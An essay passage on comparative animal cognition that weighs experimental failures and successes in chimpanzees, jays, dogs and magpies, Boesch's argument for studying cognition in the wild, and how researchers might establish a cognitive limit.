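Some sceptics doubt even the claim that chimpanzees understand seeing. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk, in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003), suggest that people may be unable to avoid imagining the chimpanzee's mind as like their own. On the *behaviour-rule account*, chimpanzees predict what others will do from what they can observe, such as which way a body is facing, without any idea of seeing or knowing. This account is hard to test because a chimpanzee that does attribute knowledge must also start from observable facts. An experiment that changes what a rival knows therefore also changes something the subject can observe, and a sceptic can explain the subject's behaviour by a rule about that instead.

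Some of these rules did make predictions, so the usual reply that they explain results only after the fact is a little unfair. One rule was that a subordinate avoids any food that a dominant has looked at, as if the dominant had put an "evil eye" on it. But in 2001 the subordinates readily took food that the experimenter had moved after the dominant saw it. A revised rule was that subordinates avoid food that a dominant has looked at in its present place. Under that rule, the chimpanzees at the table in 2008 should have avoided the piece their rival knew about even when they chose first, but they didn't.

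So the sceptics proposed rules that could have been right, and testing them improved the evidence. The reply is stronger against the general claim that some rule will always fit. Kaminski and colleagues accept that somebody could devise one for all their results, but think the variety of findings makes this extremely unlikely. Krupenye and colleagues concede that the rule "people search for things where they last saw them" would explain their own result.

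A better test would make the observable facts the same for every subject. In an experiment with 18-month-old infants, some wore a see-through blindfold and others wore an opaque one. When an adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards an object, the infants who had worn the opaque kind were less likely to follow. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, adapted the idea for chimpanzees. Kano and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*, combined it with a film about a hidden object. Discover Wildlife reports that apes that had found a barrier see-through expected an actor behind it to have seen what happened, while apes that had found it opaque did not.

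The barrier in the film looked the same to both groups, so the apes must have applied their own experience of seeing or not seeing to somebody else, which is close to what sceptics say they can't do. This counts against the sceptical answer that these apes had only learned a fact about the barrier.

### When an excuse should count

The researchers may have been right to blame the test in the 1990s, but blaming it whenever an ape fails would make claims about animal minds *unfalsifiable*, meaning that no possible result could count against them. A determined believer could have excused every failure since 1978 this way. It is reasonable to suspect the test, but not to suspect it after every failure without ever checking whether it was at fault.

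A workable criterion is that an excuse justifies setting a failure aside only if it predicts a new result that researchers then find, as Beck's explanation of the gibbons' failure did. The result must also be one that would be unlikely if the animal lacked the capacity. The philosopher Imre Lakatos used a similar standard to distinguish research programmes that are making progress from those that only protect their theories from refutation. A plausible excuse that nobody has tested is still some reason to think that the test's sensitivity was low, but a claim that needs one untested excuse after another should become less credible.

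The excuse for the bucket result meets this standard. If chimpanzees failed because they had to beg from people, they should have done better when competing with each other, and they did. The new test changed several things at once, so it didn't show which change mattered. But Kaminski and colleagues cite later experiments in which chimpanzees hid their approach to food from a human competitor, which suggests that competing mattered more than being tested with another chimpanzee.

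The clearest example began in 2002, when Povinelli and a colleague repeated the competition experiment and didn't find the effect. Defenders of the original result said that the testing area had been too small, which changed how the animals competed. In 2007, Juliane Bräuer, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello tested this explanation, which might otherwise have seemed like a convenient excuse. With the original spacing, a new group of chimpanzees behaved as those in the original experiment had, and the experiment also showed that the amount of space mattered.

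In the third experiment of Hare and colleagues' 2001 study, the experimenter hid two pieces of food, but the dominant chimpanzee saw only one being hidden. Subordinates showed no clear preference for the piece the dominant had not seen hidden. To explain this failure, the researchers noted that dominants had begun to follow subordinates to whichever barrier they approached, doing so on 34% of trials. A subordinate that will be followed anyway has little reason to consider what the dominant has seen. The researchers also suggested that keeping track of two pieces might overload a chimpanzee's memory.

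In a test where the rival can't follow, chimpanzees should succeed with two pieces if the rival's following was the problem, but still fail if memory was. The 2008 knowledge test met this condition, and its small positive effect favours the first explanation.

The excuses for chimpanzees' failures on false-belief tests have less support. Kaminski and colleagues suggested that chimpanzees might understand false beliefs but be unable to resist going for food when they know where it is. If so, they should succeed on a test that doesn't require them to choose, and they had some success in the eye-tracking study. But the chimpanzees in the 2008 study could resist the banana to some extent, since they went for it less often when the rival had watched it being put in its final place. The eye-tracking study also differed from the cup test in many other ways, so removing the choice may not explain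 the success. The evidence partly supports this excuse, and how strongly depends on whether the looking results hold up.

Sceptics should meet the same standard when they explain away a success. The two "evil eye" rules led to new predictions, but the results contradicted them.

The criterion can also be too easy to meet, since a researcher who tries enough new tests will probably see an animal pass one by luck. So a new result should count for much more once somebody has repeated it, preferably a different team.

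### Eurasian jays

Eurasian jays are a harder case, because it isn't clear whether later tests failed to detect an ability or the first reports of it were wrong. Jays hide food to eat later, and other jays steal it. In 2014, Edward Legg and Nicola Clayton gave jays two trays, only one of them visible to a bird next door. They reported that the jays put a larger share of their food in the out-of-view tray when they had a neighbour than when alone. In 2017, Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues reported that jays preferred to hide a food that the watching bird had just eaten its fill of, and so was less likely to steal.

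In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) tested whether jays could combine information about what a watcher could see and what it wanted. If they could, the jays in the first experiment should have used the out-of-view tray most when the watcher still wanted the food. Instead, they put a median of 17% of their items there, compared with 50% when the watcher was full. A second experiment, in which the jays chose which food to hide, also found no effect.

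The researchers then retested the original findings. Two experiments repeated the 2014 study, one with the same procedure and some members of the same colony. A fifth experiment checked whether a small difference in the apparatus explained why they hadn't found the 2017 effect. None of the five experiments found a significant effect. In four of the seven tests with a predicted direction, the results were in the opposite direction.

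Amodio and colleagues offer two main explanations for the failures, one of which is low power, since most of their analyses used only seven birds. Suppose each experiment had a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. If the experiments were independent, all five would miss it about a third of the time. But the original studies were also small, and with the same power they too would have needed luck to find their effects, so power low enough to explain the failures would also make the original reports weak evidence. If the power was high, the failures count heavily against those reports.

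The other possible explanation is that the birds had changed. Many had taken part in the earlier studies and were now about five years older. They had also been through years of experiments in which nobody stole the food they hid, so they may have stopped bothering to protect it. They still hid roughly as much food as before, so they would have to have lost interest only in protecting it, which is possible. Males in the same colony have reliably adjusted the food they share with a female to what she has recently eaten, so the jays do respond to what another bird wants when they have a lasting reason to.

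Amodio and colleagues admit that they can hardly test whether the jays lacked the motivation to protect their food, because the only clear sign of that motivation is that a jay protects its food. New birds would help, but no other laboratory keeps the species. The researchers could let the jays start losing food to birds that had watched them hide it. If a lack of motivation explains the failure, the jays should begin to use the out-of-view tray again, but only when another bird is watching. A jay that avoided the visible tray all the time might just have learned that food disappears from it.

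Until somebody finds a result like that, neither excuse justifies setting the five experiments aside. The experiments should make people considerably less confident in the reports of 2014 and 2017. They are much weaker evidence that jays can't take account of what another bird sees or wants, because all five tested a few experienced birds in nearly the same situation.

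## Boesch's case for testing under natural complexity

The jays' years in the laboratory may have changed how they behaved on a test. The primatologist Christophe Boesch, who has studied wild chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire for about 40 years, thinks that captivity also changes what an animal can do. If so, an animal can fail a fair test because it never developed a capacity that other members of its species have. The result would be correct for that animal, but it would be a mistake to generalize it to the species.

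Boesch (2021), in *Identifying animal complex cognition requires natural complexity*, relies on four premises:

1. Cognitive abilities develop through experience, both in early life and in adulthood.
2. Captivity provides much less varied experience than the wild.
3. Laboratory tests isolate one or two factors, while wild animals have to weigh many at once, so the tests miss the abilities that complex problems require.
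4. Modern statistics can separate the effects of many factors in observations of wild animals, so researchers no longer need captivity to control them.

Boesch concludes that the failures of captive animals don't show what a species lacks, and that researchers should study animal cognition in the animals' natural environment. The claim about failures depends mainly on the first two premises, while the advice to work in the wild depends on all four.

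### "One cognition" and experience-specific cognition

Boesch argues for *experience-specific cognition*, the view that animals develop the abilities their lives require. He rejects what he calls the "one cognition" view, that all members of a species develop much the same abilities however they live, so a few healthy chimpanzees can represent all the others. On Boesch's view, a chimpanzee that has to find scattered fruit trees in dense forest should develop a better spatial memory than one whose keepers bring it food. He sees the same thing in humans, citing a study in which children with more older siblings understood false beliefs better, while younger siblings made no difference.

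Bräuer and colleagues also reject "one cognition", but they avoid calling some forms of cognition more sophisticated than others. Boesch does rank them because he wants to find the upper limit of what a species can do.

Boesch's main example of the mistake is Daniel Povinelli's group of seven chimpanzees, which begged from people who had buckets over their heads. In *Mothers, Environment, and Ontogeny Affect Cognition* (2020), Boesch points out that five were hand-reared orphans and the other two had been separated from their mothers after a year. They grew up together, without older chimpanzees, whereas a wild chimpanzee stays with its mother constantly until it is about ten. Povinelli thought his animals were healthier than wild ones, which often suffer from infections and parasites, and that contact with people might even have improved their understanding of objects. Boesch replies that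 captive chimpanzees show signs of distress and trauma, and that the results may apply only to "seven captive orphan chimpanzees in a peer group".

Researchers have coined acronyms for unrepresentative chimpanzee and human subjects. In 2010 David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins described most chimpanzees in psychological studies as BIZARRE (Barren, Institutional, Zoo, And other Rare Rearing Environments). The acronym is modeled on WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich, Democratic), which describes the people who, by Boesch's figures, made up 96% of the subjects in psychological studies but only 12% of humanity.

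Michael Webster and Christian Rutz's STRANGE framework, from 2020, applies to any species. The name stands for Social background, Trappability and self-selection, Rearing history, Acclimation and habituation, Natural changes in responsiveness, Genetic make-up, and Experience. Wild animals in a study can also be unrepresentative. Those that approach a researcher's apparatus, for example, may be unusually bold.

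The crow in the worked example shows how much an animal's upbringing could matter. With good positive controls, a failure lowered the belief that this particular crow could reason about causes from 0.5 to 0.08. Now suppose we want to know whether crows as a species can develop the ability. If they can, assume that a crow reared in a laboratory has only a 50% chance of doing so. The same failure then lowers the belief that the species can develop it from 0.5 to only 0.35. Even a perfect test would lower it only to 0.33, because the crow's upbringing might have kept it from developing the ability. Later tests should therefore use crows with different upbringings.

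### How much upbringing matters

The most relevant evidence for the first premise comes from chimpanzees. In experiments around 1970, chimpanzees reared in very impoverished captive conditions had lasting cognitive deficits compared with wild-born chimpanzees that also lived in captivity. Brain scans show less cortical folding in nursery-reared chimpanzees than in captive chimpanzees reared by their mothers. These findings are good reasons not to generalise from orphans. They are weaker evidence that captivity itself causes the harm, since the mother-reared animals were captive too.

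Much of Boesch's other evidence comes from enrichment experiments, in which researchers make a bare cage more interesting. Adding a running wheel and some tubes and balls is enough to change rats' brains considerably, and enrichment often improves learning and memory. The benefits grow with the complexity of the surroundings and the time spent in them. Boesch reasons that growing up in a forest should therefore have a much larger effect.

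This is a large extrapolation. The comparison animals lived in nearly empty cages, so the experiments may mostly show the harm done by deprivation. Once an animal has company, exercise and things to explore, further complexity may help much less. Boesch admits that the question of how much larger the effects would be in nature "cannot be answered at present".

The second premise is easier to support. Wild chimpanzees live in communities of 25 to 125 animals, which split into small parties whose members keep changing. Captive groups average 4.6 animals and are always together. Wild chimpanzees spend about 22% of the day looking for food, while keepers feed captive ones. But animals with poorer lives don't necessarily do worse on every test, and direct comparisons of wild and captive animals have had mixed results.

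McCune, Jablonski and colleagues (2019), in *Captive jays exhibit reduced problem-solving performance compared to wild conspecifics*, found that wild jays worked out how to extract food faster than captive ones. But among the birds that succeeded, the captive ones were just as quick to do it again. They may have had trouble discovering the solution, or been less willing to try, rather than had trouble remembering it. Cauchoix, Hermer and colleagues (2017), in *Cognition in the field*, gave great tits a task in which the rewarded location kept changing, and wild and captive birds did about equally well. Both groups came from the same population, so this comparison probably shows more about the effect of being tested in captivity than the effect of growing up in it.

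Captive apes also acquire skills that wild apes rarely or never show. Some have learned to use many symbols, and many point to food they want a person to give them. Boesch himself cites evidence that orangutans more familiar with people explored more and were less afraid of new things.

In *Listening to the Appeal from the Wild* (2020), Boesch answers a similar objection, that captive studies have revealed many impressive abilities. He thinks this is beside the point, because the animals might have achieved more with a better life. That is a fair answer for skills in which wild apes have more practice than captive ones, but not for skills in which wild apes have none. Experience-specific cognition can explain why apes learn these latter skills from people, but it also implies that the wild isn't always the best place to find out what a species can do.

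### Caged apes and pet dogs

Following a pointing finger is one of the skills that seem to depend on living with people. Dogs often do better at it than apes, and some researchers think that domestication gave dogs a special ability to understand human gestures. But most of the dogs tested were pets, and most of the apes tested lived in cages.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2019), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, found a similar problem in studies that compared apes with children. All the studies they list reported that the children did better. But the apes were in cages and the children weren't, and the two groups also differed in testing location, preparation, selection, test procedure and age. The studies therefore couldn't separate the effect of species from that of these other differences.

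*Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* cites a review of 71 studies in which 99% of the primates, but fewer than 1% of the dogs, had a barrier in their testing area. The 16 dogs that did all came from an experiment by Kirchhofer and colleagues (2012), *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*. In this experiment, a person requested one of two objects behind the animal by pointing to it ("imperative" pointing), and the animal earned a reward by handing over the right one. This gave the chimpanzees a clear reason to pay attention, but they failed to use the gesture, while the dogs succeeded. However, the dogs behind a barrier did significantly worse than the other dogs. Different people had also tested the two species in different places.

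Hopkins, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, changed the task so that the chimpanzee already had an object to return, and the experimenter pointed to one of three tubes through which to return it. The chimpanzees differed a good deal, but overall their results rivalled those reported for pet dogs. *Prelinguistic human infants and great apes show different communicative strategies* offers a simpler explanation. The experimenter's finger was only 5 to 10 centimetres from the correct tube, so the chimpanzees might just have used the tube nearest the hand.

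The barrier probably doesn't explain everything. In another experiment, children aged 18 and 36 months followed pointing almost perfectly with or without a barrier, though the barrier made them gesture more and reach less. But the task was so easy for them that a small effect on their accuracy would not have shown. A better comparison would test dogs and apes with similar experience of people, behind the same barrier and with the same distance between finger and object. If the apes still did much worse, that would be reasonable evidence of a difference between species. Testing wild apes wouldn't solve the problem, because they have even less experience of human pointing.

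### Choosing a hammer

Boesch's best evidence for the third and fourth premises comes from the stones and clubs that Taï chimpanzees use to crack nuts. Panda nuts are so hard that they require a heavy stone. Such stones are rare, and undergrowth usually limits visibility to about 30 metres. In the early 1980s, Boesch and Hedwige Boesch marked every suitable stone and recorded its position. The chimpanzees chose from about five stones on average, and in 63% of cases they carried the one closest to the nut tree. Random choice would have produced that result about a fifth of the time.

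Boesch thought that this required comparing distances in different directions, which he says children can't do reliably until about nine. But on these figures alone, a chimpanzee could usually find the closest stone more easily, by searching outwards from the tree until it came across one. Boesch suspects that people ignored the study because its simple statistical test sorted weights and distances into categories and couldn't adjust for other factors. A later reanalysis with a mixed model confirmed the original result.

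An ordinary regression estimates how one factor affects an outcome when the others stay the same, such as how distance affects a chimpanzee's choice between hammers of equal weight. But it treats every choice as independent, and field researchers often have many choices from only a few animals. Suppose one female likes heavy hammers and usually feeds near anvils, the hard surfaces on which chimpanzees place the nuts. Her choices alone could make it look as if chimpanzees in general prefer heavier hammers when the anvil is close.

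A *mixed model* gives each animal its own baseline, and can also let the effect of distance vary from animal to animal, while estimating the pattern across all of them. It is called mixed because it combines general effects, such as the effect of distance, with variation between the particular animals, places or occasions in the sample.

Sirianni, Mundry and Boesch (2015), in *When to choose which tool*, applied this method to Coula nuts. As the Max Planck Society's *Cracking the case* explains, the researchers followed one of five adult females from dawn to dusk each day for two five-month seasons. Whenever she picked up a hammer, they marked the spot. The next day they went back and measured all the objects she could have used instead, along with each object's distance from the anvil. This let them compare the hammer she chose with those she rejected. They found that the chimpanzees:

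- preferred stone to wood, and hard wood to soft wood
- chose heavy stones, but relatively light wooden hammers
- chose heavier hammers when the anvil was closer
- chose lighter hammers when they were going to crack the nuts up in a tree.

The analysis also accounted for which female was choosing, where she was, how many hammers were available and how far the nut season had progressed. The most interesting findings are the two suggesting that the chimpanzees considered where they would use a hammer before picking it up. With only five females, though, the study is better evidence of what some chimpanzees can do than of how common the skill is.

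Boesch argues that no captive experiment would have revealed this flexibility, because laboratories deliberately simplify the problem. In the two captive experiments he illustrates, the chimpanzees had one type of hard, flat anvil and round, very hard hammers. The criticism is fair if someone uses those experiments to judge how well chimpanzees choose tools. But an experimenter could vary weight, distance and the position of the anvil together, so the third premise is a criticism of common practice rather than a limit on what laboratories can do.

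Simplifying a problem also has advantages. In *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?* (2012), chimpanzees were given three hammers that differed only in weight, and they used weight to choose between them. In a forest, heavier objects tend to be larger or made of different material, so it is much harder to be sure that chimpanzees are choosing by weight.

### What wild chimpanzees find and fail to find

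Finding fruit is a similar problem on a larger scale. A Taï chimpanzee lives in a territory of at least 20 square kilometres, where a tree has ripe fruit for a month at most. Boesch cites an estimate that someone walking in a straight line would come across a fruiting tree once every 10 to 21 kilometres. A chimpanzee that travelled two to four kilometres a day in a random direction would therefore find one about every three to ten days. Yet chimpanzees eat fruit from about eight species daily, so they can't be relying on chance. In tests of spatial ability, by contrast, captive chimpanzees typically sit and keep track of grapes hidden under cups. Boesch isn't surprised that they do poorly, since their lives have given them little practice.

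It is harder to say how wild chimpanzees find the trees. They might remember where the trees are, smell the fruit, hear other animals feeding or follow a companion. Boesch's team used models with four to six factors of interest and up to seven control variables to separate such possibilities. But *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a review of research on animals' memory of past events, warns that field observations often cannot rule out the use of cues in the environment.

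Janmaat (2019), in *What animals do not do or fail to find*, suggests using wild animals' failures to study their cognition. She looks at what animals fail to find, what they don't do, and what they do only under certain conditions. For example, if chimpanzees often walked past fruiting trees they had never visited, smell and sight alone would poorly explain how reliably they reach trees they had visited before.

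Janmaat and two colleagues had already used mistakes in this way in 2013, when they studied times when Taï chimpanzees looked up into trees that had no fruit. An animal can't see or smell fruit that isn't there, so it must have had some other reason to look. The chimpanzees made these inspections more often once they had tasted the first fruit of a species that season, and more often for species whose trees tend to fruit at the same time. This suggests that they use what they find in one tree to predict what they will find in others.

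These failures are informative because an animal without such expectations would be unlikely to make the same pattern of mistakes. A chimpanzee's passing a tree full of fruit is less informative, since the chimpanzee may have eaten enough or be avoiding a rival.

### Sharing meat

In several experiments, captive chimpanzees have shared little food. Boesch thinks this is because sharing has little point when everyone gets plenty to eat every day. In 1994 he reported that Taï chimpanzees that joined a hunt got more meat than bystanders, and he took this as evidence of cooperation. Critics, including Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, thought the observations lacked adequate controls. The hunters might, for example, have got more meat because they begged harder.

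Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2018), in *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees*, tested this in two other groups in the same forest. They observed 143 hunts, of which 80 succeeded. Excluding the animal that caught the prey, 97% of the hunters that begged for meat received some, compared with 70% of the bystanders that begged. Hunters didn't beg for longer or harass the owner of the meat more often, and bystanders waiting on the ground often reached the meat before them.

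In a mixed model that controlled for age, sex, rank, prey size, the amount of fruit available and several other factors, the estimated odds of getting meat were 48 times as high for hunters as for bystanders. The estimate is very imprecise because so few hunters went without meat, and its confidence interval runs from about 8 to an implausibly large number. The result is good evidence that hunters have an advantage, but not of how large it is.

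The model can adjust only for the factors it includes, and friendship wasn't one of them. In another paper from the same year, *Social bonds facilitate cooperative resource sharing in wild chimpanzees*, Samuni and colleagues conclude that social bonds were a key factor in who received a share. If chimpanzees tend to hunt with their friends, some of the meat that seems to be a reward for hunting may be a favour to a friend. Researchers can add friendship to a model if they have measured it, but they can't add a factor that nobody has thought of. Random assignment in an experiment balances even unknown factors on average, but nobody can randomly assign chimpanzees to join a hunt.

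The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Boesch writes that statistical controls make natural observations "equivalent and sometimes superior" to captive experiments. The statistician Roger Mundry, whom he quotes in support, says only that the right models bring the validity of such observations "much closer" to that of experiments, which is easier to defend. Unlike the 1994 study, the new analysis does answer the objection that hunters simply begged harder.

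It doesn't overturn the captive results, though, because the two kinds of study measured somewhat different things. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports that apes actively hand over food in only about 1–4% of observed cases of sharing, and that the owner mostly just lets another animal take some. *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders* describes an experiment in which captive chimpanzees with food didn't favour a partner over a bystander just because they had worked together. An animal's distance from the food seemed to matter more. Perhaps the captive chimpanzees had no need to reward a partner, as Boesch would predict. Researchers could test that by making cooperation necessary for getting scarce food over many weeks and seeing whether owners began to favour their partners.

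### What a field success leaves open

Tomasello and Call also argue that field observations show what animals do, but that only controlled experiments can reveal the mental processes behind it. Boesch compares Povinelli's chimpanzees, which often failed to distinguish food attached to a rope from food lying beside it, with animals that live high in trees. In 40 years in African forests, he never saw a monkey jump onto a branch that was too thin, too far away or not attached to the tree. A monkey that often made such mistakes wouldn't live long. But it may judge branches through a well-practised skill of seeing and moving, without any general idea of what it means for two things to be connected, and that skill might not help it with a rope.

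Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson made a similar point in 1990 about when an animal's behaviour shows that it has beliefs and desires. One of their examples was an experiment in which a food bowl moved away from chicks twice as fast as they approached it, and came towards them if they walked away. The chicks kept running towards the food. In a farmyard, that behaviour would look as if they knew how to get what they wanted. Only the strange arrangement showed that they didn't understand the effect of their own movements.

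The hammer study is open to the same doubt. A female that chooses a light hammer for a long journey may be planning ahead, or she may have learned from years of tiring journeys to pick up light hammers when the anvil is far away.

Boesch calls Tomasello and Call's argument "perfectly logical" but says it works only if the experimental animals have had the same experience of life as wild ones. Otherwise, an experiment may show how captive animals solve a problem but not how wild ones do. This objection is a good reason to be careful about generalising from captive to wild animals, but it doesn't establish what the wild animals are thinking.

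Experiments in the wild can answer both concerns. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded alarm calls to wild vervet monkeys in Kenya. The monkeys responded differently to the calls for different predators, even though no predator was there. Sirianni and colleagues later gave Taï chimpanzees hammers with altered weights and recorded how the chimpanzees lifted them. Boesch cites this work as evidence that the chimpanzees judge weight by eye. He considers such experiments somewhat less natural than pure observation, but they use animals with a normal upbringing and let researchers change one thing at a time.

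How natural a test needs to be also depends on its purpose. *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition* points out that comparative psychologists may reasonably ask how many species can open a box as a human does, while behavioural ecologists want to know why an ability evolved. Answering the second question requires a test with high *ecological validity*, meaning one that closely matches the problems a species meets in its natural life. An artificial test can still answer the first question if the animals have had a fair chance to develop the ability.

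Even if field observations couldn't reveal any mental process, Boesch would still be right that a failure by seven orphans is weak evidence about chimpanzees in general. But he goes too far if he means that captive failures can never count against a species, because researchers can compare captive groups with different histories, as he recommends. Chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo had a richer social life than Povinelli's group, and they did understand whether a tool was connected to food. They still didn't seem to understand whether a tool was intact. That failure may also have come from life in captivity, but captivity would be a less plausible explanation if mother-reared and wild-born chimpanzees failed the same test.

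## Howard and Barron on how to establish a cognitive limit

A failure shared by chimpanzees with very different histories might reveal something that chimpanzees can't do. Few researchers set out to find such limits, and comparative cognition has mostly studied the tasks that animals can do. In *Understanding the limits to animal cognition*, Howard and Barron (2024) argue that identifying the tasks animals can't do is just as important, and that more researchers should try. The two were on opposite sides of an earlier dispute about whether honeybees respond to number. Scarlett Howard led the experiments, and Andrew Barron co-wrote the paper that explained the results without number.

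Howard and Barron give two reasons for studying limits. Knowing what different animals can't do would help people appreciate how varied animal intelligence is, and would help settle how cognition evolves. To work out when an ability arose, researchers need to know which living species lack it. Bitterman's suggestion that a reptilian ancestor of birds and mammals evolved a new learning mechanism depends on the failures of goldfish, toads and turtles as much as on the successes of rats and monkeys. A record of successes doesn't show which species lack an ability, because a species with no recorded success may have failed the test or may never have been tested.

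Howard and Barron identify three problems that have put researchers off:

- The epistemic problem is how anyone can confidently infer a limit from a null or negative result.
- The practical problem is how to be certain that a failure reveals a limit and not a fault in the method or design.
- The publication problem is the field's bias towards positive and exciting results.

The epistemic and practical problems overlap, but statistics can help with only part of the epistemic one. Equivalence tests and Bayes factors can help show that an animal did about as well as it would have by guessing, but researchers need other experiments to find out why.

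### What counts as a limit

Howard and Barron describe limits as tasks that exceed an animal's cognitive abilities. Because animals fail for many other reasons, it helps to define a *cognitive limit* more fully, as a task that exceeds an animal's cognitive abilities even after researchers have removed the other causes of failure. A claim about a limit should also state which animals it covers, how much training they had, and what the conditions were. Otherwise, it is easy to mistake another cause of failure for a limit.

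One such thing is slow learning. Farrar, Altschul and colleagues (2020), in *Trialling Meta-Research in Comparative Cognition*, quote a study of whether dogs understand that one solid object can't pass through another. All 28 dogs failed and showed no sign of learning over 50 trials. The researchers wrote that this called into question an earlier suggestion that dogs have this understanding or can acquire it. That is fair, but it would be going too far to say that dogs *can't* acquire it, because 50 trials can only show that they don't learn it quickly. Harlow's monkeys needed hundreds of problems to form a learning set, and Schweinfurth and Frommen mention chimpanzees that showed evidence of understanding human words only after years of training.

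A preference can also look like a limit. The animal could do something else but doesn't, like the gibbons that chose badly when the reward was celery. An experimenter can check for this by making the neglected option more valuable. If the animal then chooses it, the earlier failure wasn't due to a limit.

Populations of the same species can also differ. When several institutions compared the working memory of primates, animals of the same species performed differently at different sites, perhaps because some had more experience of such tasks. Schweinfurth and Frommen give a similar example from the wild. Carrion crows breed in pairs across most of their range, but in some populations the pairs regularly accept helpers at the nest. Someone who had watched only populations without helpers would have been wrong about the species as a whole.

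Individuals within a group differ too. In Povinelli's work with the trap-tube, a chimpanzee called Megan was right on 80 of 100 trials, while no other chimpanzee did significantly better than chance. Without Megan, the experiment would have looked like evidence that chimpanzees can't learn the task. No number of failures can rule out an ability in a species as surely as one clear success can establish it.

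### Ruling out the other explanations

Researchers are used to asking how an animal might have passed a test without having the capacity being tested. Schweinfurth and Frommen want them to think just as hard, before collecting any data, about how an animal that has the capacity might fail. The usual tool is a positive control, which can be a repeat of an earlier finding, to show that the experimenter and the setting can produce a success, or a check that each animal understands the apparatus. In one experiment, chimpanzees could use a device to give each other food. Only those that had passed the checks on understanding the device returned favours, so a researcher who skipped the checks might have missed the effect.

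Leaving out the animals that fail such a check could make a species look cleverer than it is, since the remaining animals may be the brightest. This bias is harmless when the aim is to establish a limit, because the case for a limit is stronger if even the animals that understand the apparatus fail the main test.

Thomas's idea of using an easier task as a control works best when the task is only slightly easier. Suppose an animal can remember which cup holds food when there are two, three or four cups, but not when there are five. Adding the fifth cup changes the task very little. We would learn much less from an animal that was tested only on one very hard version and failed. Bastos and Taylor similarly recommend looking more closely at how animals succeed at some tasks and fail at others. Sticklebacks and minnows perform differently in a maze depending on how complex it is. Schweinfurth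 and Frommen take this as a warning that a complicated maze could make fish seem to lack an ability they have. A researcher could also look for a limit by starting with a maze the fish can manage and making it harder in small steps.

Even a clear boundary between success and failure may not be a cognitive limit. Honeybees could tell three items from four but not four from five, until researchers increased the penalty for mistakes. A harder problem may need more effort or attention, so an animal can be motivated enough for one level but not for the next. The experimenter should therefore retest the animal at the level where it failed, using better rewards, stronger penalties and more training. If the boundary doesn't move, it is a much better candidate for a limit.

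A researcher should also try more than one kind of test. Schweinfurth and Frommen recommend using complementary procedures to find out whether animals are unable to solve a problem in general or only in one setting. If two tests both require an animal to trust a human's gesture, for instance, they share that obstacle even if the room and food differ.

The tests also have to measure the same capacity, which is hard to guarantee. Bastos and Taylor describe a study that gave 200 pheasant chicks three foraging tasks and found no consistent differences in problem-solving between individuals. They take this as a sign that motivation, not ability, mainly determined how well the chicks did. That is possible if motivation varied from task to task, but the tasks may also have required different abilities. Either way, it would be a mistake to conclude that a chick that failed all three had failed three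 tests of one capacity.

A claim about a species also requires testing enough animals. Farrar, Altschul and colleagues examined 116 experiments on how animals understand physical objects, and the median sample was seven animals. If one in ten members of a species could pass a test, seven picked at random would all fail 48% of the time (0.9⁷). With 28 animals, as in the study of dogs, all would fail 5% of the time. In 13 of the 116 experiments, only a minority passed, at most a quarter of the sample.

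These figures assume that the animals are a random sample of the species, which they almost never are. Testing seven more apes from the same zoo, for example, may add little. Schweinfurth and Frommen suggest that laboratories collaborate, since no single laboratory can easily vary its animals' upbringing.

### Magpies and shiny objects

Schweinfurth and Frommen's example of a good positive control is a magpie experiment prompted by European folklore, which portrays the birds as compulsive thieves of shiny things. In *'The thieving magpie'?*, Shephard, Lea and Hempel de Ibarra (2014) tested wild magpies and eight captive ones from rescue centres. According to Zielinski's *Magpies don't like shiny things*, the researchers offered the captive birds a pile of silver screws and a pile of blue ones, and none of the birds touched either.

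The wild magpies lived at eight sites on a university campus. The researchers first put out food alone, then two piles of nuts, each with a pile of objects 30 centimetres away. One pile of objects contained shiny metal screws, foil rings and a piece of aluminium foil, and the other contained screws and rings painted matt blue. The University of Exeter's *New study takes the shine off magpie folklore* reports that magpies touched a shiny object only twice in 64 tests. Both times, a bird picked up a silver ring and immediately dropped it. Zielinski adds that this happened after the food had gone, so the birds may have been checking whether the rings were edible.

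The nuts show that the magpies were hungry enough to come close to the objects. The wild birds were wary of both the shiny and the blue objects. If the researchers had used only shiny ones, nobody could have told whether the birds were avoiding the shine or avoiding anything new.

Schweinfurth and Frommen slightly overstate how readily the magpies picked up the food. The birds took longer to start eating when objects were nearby, and they ate less. This is good evidence that they noticed the objects, but it also means the food control can't rule out that fear hid a mild attraction to them.

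To test that, researchers could leave the objects in place until the birds stopped being wary, and then see whether they preferred the shiny ones. They would need to set the waiting time in advance, because familiarity can also remove the response they are looking for. Schweinfurth and Frommen mention cichlid fish that become less aggressive towards a mirror as they get used to it. The researchers could also offer the same screws and rings to a species that collects such things. *The Neophobia Hypothesis* gives the example of the satin bowerbird, which may add conspicuous objects to the structure it builds. If bowerbirds took the rings and magpies still didn't, the choice of rings would be unlikely to explain the magpies' result.

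Later evidence suggests that the wariness is real. In field tests described in *Birds Decorating Their Nests With Plastic May Suffer Less Egg Depredation*, magpies could take quail eggs from a plain artificial nest or from one with pieces of white plastic. They took an egg from the decorated nest first in only about a third of cases. They were also slower to raid that nest in both the first trial and the repeat, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first.

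The magpie experiment is strong evidence against a compulsion. If magpies touched a shiny object in one test in ten, the chance of seeing two or fewer contacts in 64 tests would be about 4%. The true chance is probably higher, because the tests came from eight sites and weren't fully independent. Shephard and colleagues make a suitably narrow claim, that they found no "unconditional attraction" to shiny objects. The experiment is a useful model of how to control a negative result, but it doesn't establish a cognitive limit, because it concerns what magpies like rather than what they can do.

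### Which failures to publish

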